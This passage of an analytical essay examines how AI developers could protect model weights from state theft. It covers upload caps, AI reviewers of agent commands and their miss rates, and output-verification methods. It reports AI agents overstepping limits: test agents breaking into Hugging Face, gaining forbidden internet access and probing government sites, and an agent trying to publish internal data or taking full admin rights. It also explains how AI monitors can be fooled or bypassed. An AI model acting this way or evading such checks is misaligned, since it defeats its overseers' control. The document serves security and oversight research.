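This may already apply to AI companies. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the American company Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and people who had run hacking campaigns for states. According to the defence and strategy publication War on the Rocks (2025), Gladstone found that Chinese parts in data centres provide back doors, and that developers have no alternative supplier for some of these parts. It also judged that China's intelligence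 services probably already have access to important intellectual property, including model weights. These claims rest largely on interviews that outsiders can't check.

Early security helps most against attacks that take a long time to prepare. A developer that chooses its suppliers carefully and vets its staff now leaves attackers fewer ways in later. It can do less in advance about a state that is willing to threaten people or use force.

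### What a short window changes

Since part of the effort can't grow quickly, an attacker with little time can't use all its money. Suppose a state can usefully spend at most $2 billion a year on one target before it runs out of skilled people and routes to try. The window is the time from its decision to try as hard as it can until the file stops being worth stealing. For a target with a hardness of $5 billion, the same formula gives the following chances. The last column is for a state whose earlier work, such as implants and spies already in place, is worth $3 billion of spending.

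| Window | Useful new spending | Chance, starting from nothing | Chance, with earlier access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.5 billion | 10% | 50% |
| 6 months | $1 billion | 18% | 55% |
| 2 years | $4 billion | 55% | 75% |
| 5 years | $10 billion | 86% | 93% |

A state that starts from nothing and has six months is no more dangerous with $10 billion than with $1 billion. This answers the surge argument well if AI advances very quickly and rivals notice late, but poorly if a rival prepared early, because most of the danger then comes from work it did before the six months began.

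The window may also stay open longer than people expect. The owner of a very superhuman model will build a better one, which it also has to protect, and a rival who failed to steal the first can use what it learned to try for the second. So a short window makes each file easier to protect, but a developer that has to guard a series of them for five years is closer to the bottom row of the table.

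### Secrets that states failed to keep

People who expect a surge to succeed cite past thefts of closely guarded secrets. The US government seems to have tried everything to protect the design of the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a town that appeared on no map, where families arrived under code names and children went to school behind fences. Soviet spies on the staff passed on the design anyway, which is why Ladish and Heim count the Manhattan Project among the failures to protect a secret even when the stakes were high.

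Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project shows that fences and wartime discipline do little against an insider who wants to help another country. But the spies stole knowledge, and the Soviet Union still needed four years after the first American test to make the material and explode a bomb. A thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product, if he also has the computers to run it. Secrecy did help against Nazi Germany. According to Aschenbrenner, physicists resisted it in 1939 and 1940, but the project imposed it just in time to protect crucial results.

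Ladish says that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property, and that China stole much of the design and built a similar-looking fighter. The hackers got in through contractors with weaker security and moved from there to other companies. AI developers also depend on many suppliers, so this method should worry them. But aircraft plans have to be shared among the many companies that make the parts, while model weights don't. The lesson for developers may be to give as few outside companies as possible access to the weights.

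The theft from the US government's personnel office included 22 million records and many fingerprints. Applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, past relationships and foreign contacts, information a blackmailer would want. The CIA kept its staff in a different database, but Ladish explains that China could still identify officers posing as diplomats by looking for diplomats who were missing from the stolen records. The United States had to bring a number of these officers home.

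This breach matters mainly as an example of a state collecting information years before needing it. A foreign service may already have a file on anyone who held an American clearance at the time and now guards model weights. The breach does not show whether anyone can guard a file in an isolated data centre, because a personnel database has to serve offices all over the government.

The attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant is the best evidence against trusting isolation alone. Iran kept the plant's control systems off the internet, but the attackers still got their software inside and damaged the centrifuges. However, they only had to get a small program in, while someone stealing a model would have to get terabytes out. The attack is therefore better evidence of how well a state could sabotage an AI data centre than of whether it could copy a model.

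The public record of attacks is a biased sample. Ladish notes that most of the targets on leaked lists from the National Security Agency, America's electronic spy service, never appeared in public reports of breaches. Several national security experts told RAND much the same about the attacks they knew of. Successful defences are also hard to see, because few governments announce a rival's failed attempts. Two of the four cases, the F-35 and the personnel office, were probably routine espionage against targets with routine protection, so they don't show what happens when both sides try much harder.

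### What could blunt a surge

A larger attack is easier to notice, because ten times as many intrusions, bribes and threats give the developer ten times as many chances to catch one. A single discovery may reveal methods the attacker is using elsewhere and prompt the developer to lock everything down. Hardness in the formula would then rise with spending, and a surge would gain the attacker less than in the simple version.

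Detecting intruders protects a model only if the developer finds them before they copy it. RAND reports that most state-level intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. A developer that finds them after the theft can use what it learns to protect the next model, but it can't recover the stolen copy.

Governments can also threaten to punish the thief. This works fairly well in ordinary times, when a state caught stealing stands to lose trade, diplomatic contacts or its own spies. It works less well against a state that expects permanent inferiority if it does nothing. Cyberattacks are also harder to punish than missile strikes, because it takes time to work out who is responsible and attackers can plant evidence that implicates somebody else. The owner of very superhuman AI could eventually make far more frightening threats than any government can today, but that might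 lead a rival to act before the owner can carry them out.

Some of the surge may go into sabotage instead of theft. Thiergart and colleagues say that states have strong incentives to acquire such AI or to prevent their rivals from having it, and prevention may cost much less than acquisition. According to War on the Rocks, Gladstone found attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. A government that mainly fears falling behind might prefer to spend thousands on damage than billions on a theft that could fail. That would make theft less likely but leave the developer hardly better off. Sabotage could also help a thief, for instance by forcing the developer to move its weights from a damaged site to a less secure one.

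Defenders can try harder too. News that alarmed a rival government would probably alarm the developer's own government, which could respond with money, counterintelligence and the power to imprison people who leak secrets. Nevo's proposal for a national sprint to SL5, published by the American think tank IFP, would start that effort before an emergency. Ladish guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company can't easily pay that while its competitors don't, but a government that took the threat seriously might be able to.

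Defenders can't respond quickly because constructing buildings, getting new chips and vetting staff take years. In the first weeks of a surge, a developer can mainly restrict what it already has. It can cut the number of people with access, lower the cap on outgoing data, stop serving customers or turn the model off. Each step makes the weights harder to steal but the model less useful, and turning it off gives up the advantage that made it worth protecting. jbash thought that security strong enough to work, if it is possible at all, would basically shut a company down and hand its position to a competitor that didn't bother with it. jbash leaned towards preparing for the damage after a theft instead, but doubted that companies would do even that, since they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

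## The case that AI can make strict security cheap

jbash's complaint was about price: a company with strict enough security would more or less stop working. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, thinks this kind of estimate leaves something out. In June 2024 he argued, in Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, that a developer in the dangerous period will by assumption have powerful AI of its own. A good part of what makes strict security unbearable is labour and irritation. Somebody has to approve requests, write access rules and follow up alerts, while everyone else waits. If AI systems did this work, companies could afford policies that are hopeless with human staff.

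Shlegeris separates this from the more familiar hope that AI will find and fix flaws in software. He focuses on insiders, and he thinks this covers most outside attackers too, because an outsider usually has to start by impersonating an employee.

### Reading every command

System administrators do much of their work by typing commands that can copy files, delete them or open connections. Under the policy Shlegeris calls monitoring, an AI system reads each command and its context before the command runs. If the command looks very suspicious, the system blocks it and alerts one of the administrator's colleagues to review it. If it looks only slightly odd, the system lets it run and flags it for review without telling the administrator.

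Companies already do something like this with people. The SL5 standard requires two people to authorise any critical operation on the weights. Hardly anyone applies such a rule to ordinary work, because it would take too many people. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 employees each issue 300 commands a day. At a minute per command, human reviewers would need 5,000 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 600 people. An AI reviewer that used 3,000 tokens per command would use 900 million tokens a day. That would cost $4,500 at half a cent per thousand tokens, slightly above the price RAND gave in 2024.

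The AI reviewer will also flag some innocent commands. If it does so 0.1 per cent of the time, people will have to review 300 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of work, enough for six or seven people. The average employee would trigger a false alarm about once every three working days, which most people could probably tolerate. At a rate of 1 per cent, the company would need more than 60 investigators, and the average employee would trigger about three false alarms a day. So the false-alarm rate matters more than the price of tokens.

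Even in the good case, if one employee tries to steal the weights in a year of 250 working days, investigators have to find that attempt among about 75,000 false alerts. They could miss it, because people who have dismissed thousands of alerts tend to dismiss the next one.

### Taking the access away from people

A skilled employee might also get a command past the reviewer by making its harmful effect very hard to spot. To address this, Shlegeris proposes "trust displacement", in which an AI system does the tasks that require dangerous access and people lose that access. System administrators, for example, would describe what they wanted in English, and an administrator AI would write and run the commands. Shlegeris hopes that an attacker would find it much harder to hide a harmful effect in a plain request than in code.

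An AI administrator has no debts or relatives that a foreign service could use against it. One commenter on *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, discussing AI inspectors for agreements between rivals, added that an AI's owner can erase its memory and that nobody can recruit it as a spy.

The benefit depends on how many people lose their access. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the American staff with access to a leading company's secrets are leaking them to China, as spies or under coercion. Nevo's calculation, with this rate in place of his 2 per cent, gives the chance that a group contains no such person:

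$$0.995^{1000} \approx 0.007, \qquad 0.995^{200} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

If a company gives 1,000 people access, at least one of them is almost certainly a spy. The chance that none is a spy is 37 per cent with 200 people and 61 per cent with 100.

The rate is Dean's guess. He chose it because it roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, and he expected it to peak at 1 per cent in 2026. At 1 per cent, a list of 100 people is as risky as a list of 200 in the calculation above. His estimate was also for access to algorithmic secrets. He expected the number of people with the latest secrets to fall tenfold to 200 in 2027, and then to about 100, as AI automated more of the research and the company isolated its staff from one another. Even so, he thought a top-priority state operation would probably have somebody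 among the 200.

The list of people with access to the weights themselves can be much shorter. At Dean's starting rate, the chance that none of them is a spy is 90 per cent with 20 people and 95 per cent with ten. Trust displacement is relevant to the disagreement among RAND's experts over headcount, because the few people left on the list wouldn't have to do everyone else's sensitive work. It would also make the SL5 standard's ban on writing code interactively in a weight enclave easier to work under.

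### Narrow permissions and full investigations

Security specialists agree that each person and program should have only the access that the job requires, but almost nobody applies this principle as fully as they could. Shlegeris gives the example of SELinux, a set of tools that lets a Linux administrator specify in great detail what each program may do. He says that hardly anyone outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to configure. Companies that use this kind of tool at all tend to choose a simpler one that security people generally consider weaker.

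The annoyance comes from trial and error. Someone writes a hundred lines of permissions for a small program and runs it. It fails because one permission is missing, and they have to work out which one. Shlegeris thinks AI would be very fast at this. A program that makes a nightly backup could then have permission only to read one folder and write to one disk, and an attacker who took it over would gain only that access.

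His remaining mechanism is to have AI investigate security alerts. Companies already have software that flags unusual events, such as a server contacting a new address, but nobody has time to read the code and reconstruct what happened for every alert. With cheap AI labour, a company could investigate all 300 daily cases in the example above and pass only the unexplained ones to people. This might also help find intruders who are already inside. RAND's finding that state-level intruders mostly stay for years before anyone notices suggests that defenders are missing or ignoring a lot of evidence.

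Shlegeris says he is "very unsure" that these measures would radically reduce the overall risk. He presents his arguments as a plausible hypothesis that security will turn out to be fairly simple if companies make it a priority, not as an airtight case that SL5 will be easy. His firmest claim is that a developer with powerful AI that understands its networks well should be able to drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking substantial amounts of data out. This claim covers model weights but not a research method that somebody can memorise.

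He also pointed out that AI companies weren't planning any of these measures in 2024, though he thought they might be able to adopt them quickly. He wondered whether the models of that time were already good enough. One commenter thought not, because the models would break things all the time even when nobody was trying to fool them. According to another reply, GPT-4 was already somewhat useful for spotting suspicious actions.

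### What developers have deployed

Developers have since built something close to Shlegeris's monitor, but they mostly use it to watch AI agents instead of employees. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Early versions asked the user to approve each risky command, and people soon stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. These figures support Shlegeris's premise that people evade security measures if they are tedious enough.

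In August 2026 Anthropic began making an AI reviewer the default for most individual and team customers. To compare it with people, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the AI reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, and the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat.

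The testers were working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences, so they were probably more careless than a security officer at an AI company would be. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a spy would choose subtler ones. But the decline over a session is strong evidence for the argument about tedium, because a company that had people review every command would need them to stay alert all day.

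Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also reports tests of the reviewer on harder material. The reviewer works in two stages. A fast check looks at each action that the fixed rules haven't already allowed, and it errs heavily towards blocking. If it flags an action, the reviewer considers it again with step-by-step reasoning. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. The second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent but also let through more of the dangerous actions.

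OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, which works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate AI decides whether the agent may do something outside it. In the paper's illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing AI checked the other 720 and refused seven, and in three cases the agent stopped to ask a person. This is roughly 200 times fewer interruptions than when people approve each request.

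Both companies have measured how many bad actions the reviewers miss, and so have some outsiders. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Anthropic by inserting invented attacks into real coding sessions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a less favourable result, from a stress test of Claude Code's reviewer with deliberately ambiguous instructions.

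| Coding agent | What the AI reviewer had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Apollo's invented attacks, before and after Anthropic's improvements | 12%, then 7% |
| Claude Code | 142 actions that overstepped ambiguous instructions | 81% |
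| Codex | Invented cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Codex | Invented cases of planted text hijacking the agent | 0.7% |

The figures vary widely. The 17 per cent figure represents nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 81 per cent figure comes from a second-hand report, and it was measured on scenarios in which it was hard to tell what the user had authorised, a known weakness of the reviewer. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. An insider could exploit this weakness more easily than a careless agent could, because employees of an AI company have plausible reasons to do many dangerous things.

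These results make the false-alarm rate in the illustration look fairly realistic. At 0.4 per cent, the imaginary company would have 1,200 cases a day instead of 300. But Claude Code usually finds another way to do the job after a refusal, and it brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At OpenAI's rate of three stops per 10,000 actions, the company would have about 90 cases a day.

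When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the company's agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an AI reviewer blocked the attempt. On another occasion, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer stopped that too, a small example of AI enforcing narrow permissions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a blunter way to limit permissions. The company's coding agents can reach an approved set of internet destinations and need approval for unfamiliar ones.

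OpenAI also has a system that reviews its internal coding agents' work after the fact. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system checked tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from the company's own tests, and none triggered the highest-level alert. The system flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees notice only some problems, so this result is only weak evidence of how many cases both missed.

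METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the system between 21 July and 11 August 2026, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported. They found several weaknesses. They also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has since repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the repairs. A reviewer that catches 95 per cent of the attacks in the traffic it checks would catch about 71 per cent of all attacks if it checked only 75 per cent of the traffic, and a thief would look for the part that nobody monitors.

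### When the guard becomes the target

The main objection, made in a comment on Shlegeris's post, is that the more work a company gives to AI guards, the more an attacker gains by attacking them. Spy agencies prize system administrators' accounts because those accounts can reach nearly everything, and an AI administrator would have the same access. People have found ways to trick every generation of chatbot. The commenter expected that an insider would be most likely to know a trick that works, and that the tricked guard could then help hide the theft, for instance by deleting the records of it.

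The same commenter compared badly behaving guards to an autoimmune disease. If a security system treats every attempt to work around it as an attack, an employee who discovers that someone has taken over the system and tries to work around it will look exactly like a thief. The system might lock the employee out, and managers would probably believe the system.

AI guards built on the same model also share its weaknesses, so a message that fools one will probably fool them all. Human guards differ from each other, and a bribe that works on one may not work on the next. RAND asks for eight independent layers of defence at SL5, and several AI reviewers built on one model would count as little more than one layer.

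The developers don't claim that these systems are secure. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and that nobody should treat the reviewer as a guarantee or as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Anthropic says its reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, which include those that hold model weights.

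An AI worker might also misuse its access without any thief's help. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported in August. It also tightened its security, but not enough, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). In September one of its research models gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have.

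OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access barred. By then it was also reviewing its models' earlier activity, and according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

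OpenAI has reported no theft of weights in these incidents, and no foreign state was behind them. But they count against trust displacement in its simplest form. The argument assumes that an AI system with dangerous access is safer than a person with it. The AI systems in these incidents came from a leading developer and went well beyond what anyone had asked of them. A thief who could steer such an agent would get both its access and its skill. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* acknowledges that heavy use of AI that its developer can't trust might end the risk from spies but create a huge new one from the AI itself.

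The September pause is also evidence that AI can make strict security cheaper. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the strengthened environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that OpenAI used its strongest models for this. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired, and training resumed 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company said it had found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder ways out may remain. Still, a human team would have struggled to search so widely in 11 days, and the agents' search is the sort of cheap labour that Shlegeris had in mind.

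### Flaws in code that AI writes

A thief might prefer to attack the tools that build the defences rather than the defences themselves. As AI writes more of a developer's software, anyone who tampers with the coding model, its training data or the programs it depends on might get it to put a hidden weakness into code that guards the weights. Unlike in the SolarWinds case, the developers could see the bad lines, but they would have to find them among far more code than anyone has time to read.

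In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how someone could alter a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, so that it added a back door to what it built without leaving any trace in the program's own source code. The long comment on Shlegeris's post lists this kind of attack among the things an intruder could do after winning over the AI guards.

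To catch bad code, OpenAI has a dedicated model automatically review every code change inside the company. Its developers accepted a modest drop in the share of problems it finds in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that raises too many. That trade is sensible for honest mistakes. For deliberately hidden flaws in the software that controls access to the weights, a company would want a reviewer that catches more problems even if it raises more false alarms. The extra alarms would be manageable because that software is a small fraction of the total. The company would also want the reviewer to come from a different source than the model that wrote the code, since tampered training data could affect both if they shared a source.

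### Weaker guards and first attempts

Shlegeris proposes using weaker models as guards when stronger ones can't be trusted. A developer may have good reason to think that an older, less capable model isn't scheming against it, even if it can't be as confident about its newest one. It can then have the older model watch the newer one. Shlegeris says the techniques in his post would still apply if "humans" were replaced with "untrusted models" nearly everywhere.

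However, weaker AI monitors miss more. One commenter doubted that developers will find a system smart enough to catch suspicious actions but not so smart that giving it wide access is dangerous. OpenAI's reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and judging what the user wanted. A developer could run a weak trusted model alongside a strong untrusted one and have people review whatever either flags, although this would increase false alarms.

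Weaker guards could still be tricked. Shlegeris replies that a spy can't practise on the real target, because the company catches and fires him at the first failure. If the guard misses 7 per cent of attacks, as Claude Code's reviewer did in Apollo's tests after the improvements, a spy with one attempt has a 7 per cent chance of getting through. An outsider who can try repeatedly without consequences has a 52 per cent chance of getting through in ten attempts, if they are independent, and a near certainty in a hundred.

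This reply is strong against a single disgruntled employee and weaker against a state. On the same assumptions, a state with three spies in the right positions would have about a 20 per cent chance. Shlegeris concedes that spies can also study publicly available models at home, or have their government do it for them. Developers should probably keep the guard that protects the weights separate from anything they sell. If the guard is the same model with the same instructions as a public product, an attacker can make the first 99 attempts on their own computer.

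Developers can also limit what an attacker can say to the guard. For some jobs, Shlegeris suggests removing any text that a suspect could have written freely. An AI investigating odd network traffic, for example, would see the connections but none of the messages. Anthropic's reviewer similarly sees the user's requests and the agent's commands, but never the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. An employee can still try to deceive the reviewer through the requests they type, so this protects better against a hijacked agent than against a spy.

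### What cheap labour leaves in place

Another commenter, who liked the proposals, thought they wouldn't be easy to carry out because so much of security isn't technical. An AI investigator can only examine recorded activity. Many organisations don't record which internet addresses their machines look up, because there is too much data, and recording every opened file can slow a computer badly. A company has to invest heavily in good records before the AI can help.

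Narrow permissions also burden staff. In this commenter's experience, giving people the minimum access for the way they work now isn't enough. Somebody also has to work out how they could do the job with less access, and then persuade them to change their habits. Staff at an AI company racing its competitors may threaten to join one of them instead. The commenter thought this could go better than expected if the AI route were faster or easier than the old one, so that people chose it for their own convenience.

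Evidence since 2024 supports Shlegeris on that point. By April 2026 most use of Codex's desktop version inside OpenAI went through the AI reviewer, because it interrupts people much less. Anthropic says business customers who use its reviewer produce about 25 per cent more code changes, though that may be because the keenest users switched first. In both cases staff moved to a system that checks their agents' work because it saved them time. Neither company has shown that its researchers would accept the same checks on their own commands, or give up their access to the weights in exchange.

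Cheap AI labour also helps much less with the parts of the SL5 standard that aren't labour. A model that reads commands and writes access rules won't build shielded walls or remove a back door from a chip that a supplier has already delivered. If AI guards made the staff very hard to corrupt, a state with a billion-dollar budget would have good reason to spend it on attacking the hardware instead.

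## Whether a model's file can be kept inside a data centre

A thief who gets past the staff, the software or the hardware still has terabytes to move. The weights can leave a data centre in only two ways, as *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out: someone carries them out, or they go through the internet connection. A developer can slow the internet route by capping how much data the connection sends. A theft then takes at least

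$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{size of the file}}{\text{rate of outgoing data}}$$

A 10-terabyte file is 80 trillion bits. It takes about 2.2 hours to send at 10 gigabits a second, 9 days at 100 megabits and 2.5 years at 1 megabit.

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argues for such caps, called upload limits, because they are simple to enforce and could hold even if an attacker controls every computer that runs the model. The data centre could use an outgoing cable that physically can't carry more than the limit. Several independent devices could also measure the traffic, some built in unusual ways so that they don't share a back door.

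If attackers sharply increased their effort, they could buy more zero-days and pay bigger bribes, but the extra money wouldn't by itself speed up uploads through a well-built limit. A state would have to spend it on tampering with the limit, shrinking the file or getting someone into the data centre.

Greenblatt said he wasn't a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. He guessed there was a 25 per cent chance that limits could fairly cheaply force thieves to breach the data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that the limits would be a useful line of defence.

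### From a scenario to real controls

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese agents steal a 3-terabyte model called Agent-2 in under two hours, during a routine update. The data centre can send out about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to transmit the whole file in 30 seconds. The American company then closes many of its fastest connections, so a similar theft of its next model, the roughly 10-terabyte Agent-3, would take more than three months. That implies a cap of roughly 10 megabits a second. Even in the scenario, the cap doesn't guarantee safety against a billion-dollar operation, and officials rely on inspections and spies to warn them if China prepares one.

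In the scenario's security supplement, Dean counted weights as secure against a class of attacker if that class had at most a 5 per cent chance of stealing them within two months. For a 10-terabyte file, capping the internet connection at 15 megabits a second would meet that standard against theft over that connection. He thought restricting fast connections was the main difficulty in protecting weights from criminal gangs and insiders, and that companies would have good reason to do it in 2026.

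Anthropic started earlier, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very hard to copy the weights without being noticed, even for an attacker deep inside its systems. This is evidence that a developer can run a business with some kind of cap, but not that the cap would stop a state, because Anthropic designed these controls against non-state attackers.

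### Models that serve the public

If a popular model writes a trillion tokens a day at 4 bytes each, it sends out 4 terabytes a day, and the cap on outgoing data has to allow that much. A thief who could replace every answer with stolen data would get a 10-terabyte file out in two and a half days.

Greenblatt thinks the total need not be so large compared with the file. He starts from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule of thumb that a developer should train a model on about 20 tokens for each number in its weights. A 10-terabyte model with 5 trillion numbers would therefore be trained on 100 trillion tokens. If it also wrote 100 trillion tokens for customers in its lifetime, it would send out 400 terabytes, 40 times its own size. He argues that the total probably won't be vastly larger for a developer's best model, because a developer with enough demand for that would do better to spend more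 on training. The argument doesn't cover cheaper models, which developers train to write enormous amounts of text.

The developer can then compress what it sends. In Greenblatt's design, a weak model whose theft the developer could tolerate runs both inside and outside the protected area. The strong model's answer crosses the boundary as corrections to the weak model's predictions, and the outside copy uses them to rebuild the text. Predictable words take almost no data. Greenblatt suggested, as an optimistic case, that each token might need only 0.1 bits. That would reduce the 400 terabytes to 1.25, an eighth of the size of the model. The developer could then cap the model's lifetime output below the size of the file, so nobody could get the whole file out through the connection.

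Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model shorten its answers and then compressed them to about 3 per cent of their original size. At that ratio, 4 terabytes of answers a day would shrink to 120 gigabytes, and a 10-terabyte file would take 83 days to send out.

Another method that has been tested is based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the data centre drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the data centre for each answer. If a typical answer is 500 tokens long, serving a trillion tokens a day would send out only 2.5 gigabytes, and 10 terabytes would take 11 years. But the customer gets a worse answer than the large model would give. Among problems that the large model solved and the small one didn't, the small one solved 23 to 72 per cent after the ten questions on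 easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it did no better than when it answered its own questions, so the large model's knowledge wasn't helping it. Very superhuman AI would be much further ahead of any model that its owner could risk losing, and ten bits would probably convey even less of its advantage.

### Models that stay inside

Data leaving a data centre is much easier to cap when the model is unreleased. A cap of 1 megabit a second lets out about 10.8 gigabytes a day, enough for 1,000 researchers to each take out more than 10 megabytes, or well over a million words of plain text. Greenblatt suggests putting researchers' machines in a building beside the data centre, where they can use the model heavily over a local network, so that rejected drafts and the model's working notes never have to leave the site. The SL5 standard also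 relies on capping the data that leaves a network the public can't reach.

This suits a precursor model that mostly does AI research, but it suits very superhuman AI less well if its owner wants to use it for medicine, industry or defence, because those uses need results outside the data centre. The owner might also train a smaller model from it to sell, and that model's file, perhaps a terabyte, would have to leave too. Each such release needs an exception to the cap, and somebody has to check that the file leaving is the one the developer approved.

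### Checking that answers are genuine

When a model does serve the public, a thief who controls the machine might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. A simple filter can use a second language model to flag improbable text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that a capable thief can evade this kind of filter by keeping the text plausible, and proposes checking whether the model really wrote the answer.

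A language model gives every possible next token a probability at each step, and software picks a token using random numbers. If the developer fixes the random numbers in advance, the same model given the same question should produce the same answer. A separate, trusted machine can then repeat the work and compare the answers. Reading a finished answer is typically three to ten times faster than writing one, so the check takes less computing than the original work.

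The comparison is never exact, because chips round numbers slightly differently and honest answers sometimes differ by a few tokens. The checker has to judge whether a difference looks like rounding. On one open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues found that the thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information, while the checker wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of honest tokens. In their example of a 1-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day, the check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200.

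With this check in place, a thief must either risk being caught or take the model so slowly that it may be out of date, and worth much less, by the time the theft is complete. The check is not expected to catch every thief, because a very fast theft may finish before anyone can react.

The 2025 method sorted tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, but didn't settle how to combine these labels over time to decide when to raise an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the method with an alarm that went off at the first dangerous token. It raised a false alarm in 98 to 100 per cent of runs of 250 honest answers, and it missed every theft by an attacker who didn't know the random numbers.

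Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. It raised no false alarms in the tests, and it caught the attacker who didn't know the random numbers after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knew them was harder to catch. On one model, the method caught every theft that hid about 0.026 bits per token, but on another it missed thefts that hid 0.030 bits per token, even after all 250 answers.

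At 0.030 bits per token, a model writing a trillion tokens a day would leak about 3.8 gigabytes a day, so leaking 10 terabytes would take seven years. That assumes the thief could collect every answer. In practice he would get only the answers sent to accounts he controls and any he could intercept on the way to other customers. If he got 1 per cent of all the answers, the theft would take 700 years.

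These numbers favour the defender, but the tested models had at most a few tens of billions of parameters, far fewer than the leading ones have. The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that future traffic resembles what the developer used to set the alarm. The checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, which an attacker might steal instead. Rinberg and colleagues note that their check can't help if the model leaks its weights as part of its normal behaviour, since the trusted copy would do the same. Someone might cause this by tampering with the model's training.

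### A smaller file

The formula assumes that the thief has to send the whole file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief might shrink a model's weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of ability, which could turn a theft of months into one of days. They tested this on small models and extrapolated to larger ones, so the top of the range is uncertain. The effect on a cap would be large:

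| Cap on outgoing data | 10-terabyte file | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9 days |

A thief also has to avoid detection for that long. Brown and colleagues assume the same chance of detection every day. If *p* is that chance and *T* the number of days, the thief finishes undetected with probability

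$$(1-p)^T$$

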